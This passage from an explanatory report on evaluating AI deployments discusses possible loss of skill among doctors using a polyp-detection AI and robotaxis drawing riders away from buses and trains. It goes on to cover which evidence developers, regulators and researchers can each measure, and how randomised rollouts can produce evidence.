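| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

A study done only after the AI was introduced would have found that it raised detection by about 3 percentage points. But detection with the AI was about 3 points lower than the doctors' rate before it was introduced. If the doctors really lost skill because of the AI, such a study would count the recovery of part of that loss as a benefit.

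The study does not prove that they did. The centres were not randomly assigned to get the AI, and none went without it as a control. The number of examinations also rose by almost three-quarters between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed and the patients may have differed. The fall without AI was statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

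Randomised trials have generally found that AI helps doctors detect more growths, so an evaluator has to weigh that gain against any loss of skill. Suppose detection rises 8 points above the doctors' original level when they use AI and falls 6 points below it when they don't. AI then improves detection overall only if doctors use it in more than 6 / (8 + 6), or about 43 percent, of examinations. A hospital that always has the AI available would benefit, while one that often sends its doctors to clinics without it might not.

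Koopman and Widen warn that robotaxis could draw passengers away from trains and buses, and that the lost fares could weaken those services. Research on ride-hailing gives conflicting evidence about the first effect. Graehler, Mucci and Erhardt found in 2019 that US bus use fell by about 1.7 percent, and rail use by 1.3 percent, for each year after ride-hailing companies entered a city. But Hall, Palsson and Price found in 2018 that Uber increased use of the average US transit agency by about 5 percent after two years. Cheap petrol and remote work can also reduce public transport use, so trends in passenger numbers alone cannot settle the disagreement.

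There is less evidence for the second stage. A transit agency decides how to respond to lower fare revenue, and a government can replace the money. If it doesn't, the effect could be large. As a rule of thumb, cutting bus frequency by 1 percent reduces ridership by about half a percent. Suppose robotaxis take 500 of a bus network's 10,000 daily passengers and the agency cuts service by 5 percent to match. About 250 more passengers leave, the agency again cuts service in proportion, and another 125 leave. These shrinking losses add up to about 500 passengers beyond the original 500. If half of those additional 500 drive instead, every 100 robotaxi trips that replaced a bus trip also lead to about 50 new car trips.

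A survey of robotaxi passengers would miss all of those car trips, because the people who make them never used a robotaxi. These people would also tend to be poorer than robotaxi passengers. Walker (2026), in *The “Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete” Argument*, points out that Waymo costs about as much as Uber or slightly more, so many bus passengers could not afford to switch to it. Some would buy cars and others would ask for lifts. A parent who drives a child to and from school, going home in between, drives twice as far as the child travels.

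Walker, a public transport consultant, also worries about growing calls to let public transport decline because robotaxis will replace it. If voters or officials accept that argument, they could cut funding before many passengers have left. An evaluator should therefore track bus timetables and budgets as well as displacement shares. Without those records, the evaluator can explain how robotaxis might cause harm by weakening public transport, but can't show that they have.

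### Who can measure what

Developers, regulators and independent researchers have access to different parts of the evidence.

| | Can usually measure | Often cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Uses, system errors, users' answers just after a use, responses to randomised offers | What happens to users later, or to people who never use the system |
| Regulator | Outcomes in crash or medical records, and the same data from every company | What users would otherwise have done, unless someone asks them |
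| Independent researcher | Effects on non-users and on other services | Uses and mileage that companies keep private |

A regulator deciding whether a service will raise total harm needs to know what people give up to use it, whether or not anyone is to blame. Koopman and Widen make a similar point in their proposed definition of a loss: "Allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred." A developer accused of wrongdoing can still reasonably reply that it is responsible for its own product and not for what people give up to use it. If an informed adult takes a robotaxi instead of a slightly safer train, the company has not wronged that passenger.

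The developer also controls some of the factors that determine the shares, such as where it advertises, what it charges and whether its chatbot encourages a worried user to keep an appointment.

Regulators do not yet collect much of the data they would need. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after release, but these reports do not show what the vehicles replace. In the United States, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, the federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. The researchers recommend that developers release mileage by small area, because records of individual trips could expose where people live and travel.

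*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes regulatory monitoring and incident reports, which show what is going wrong, from studies that divide outcomes by exposure, which give stronger evidence for comparisons. To estimate displacement shares, a developer could let a university survey its recent users. This would protect the answers from commercial pressure, and the researchers would not have to find users themselves.

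A regulator can also design a rollout to produce evidence. If the health department plans to introduce the prescription service in 20 counties over two years, it can choose the order at random. Companies then cannot start where the results will look best, and the counties still waiting show what happens to patients, doctors and pharmacies without the service.
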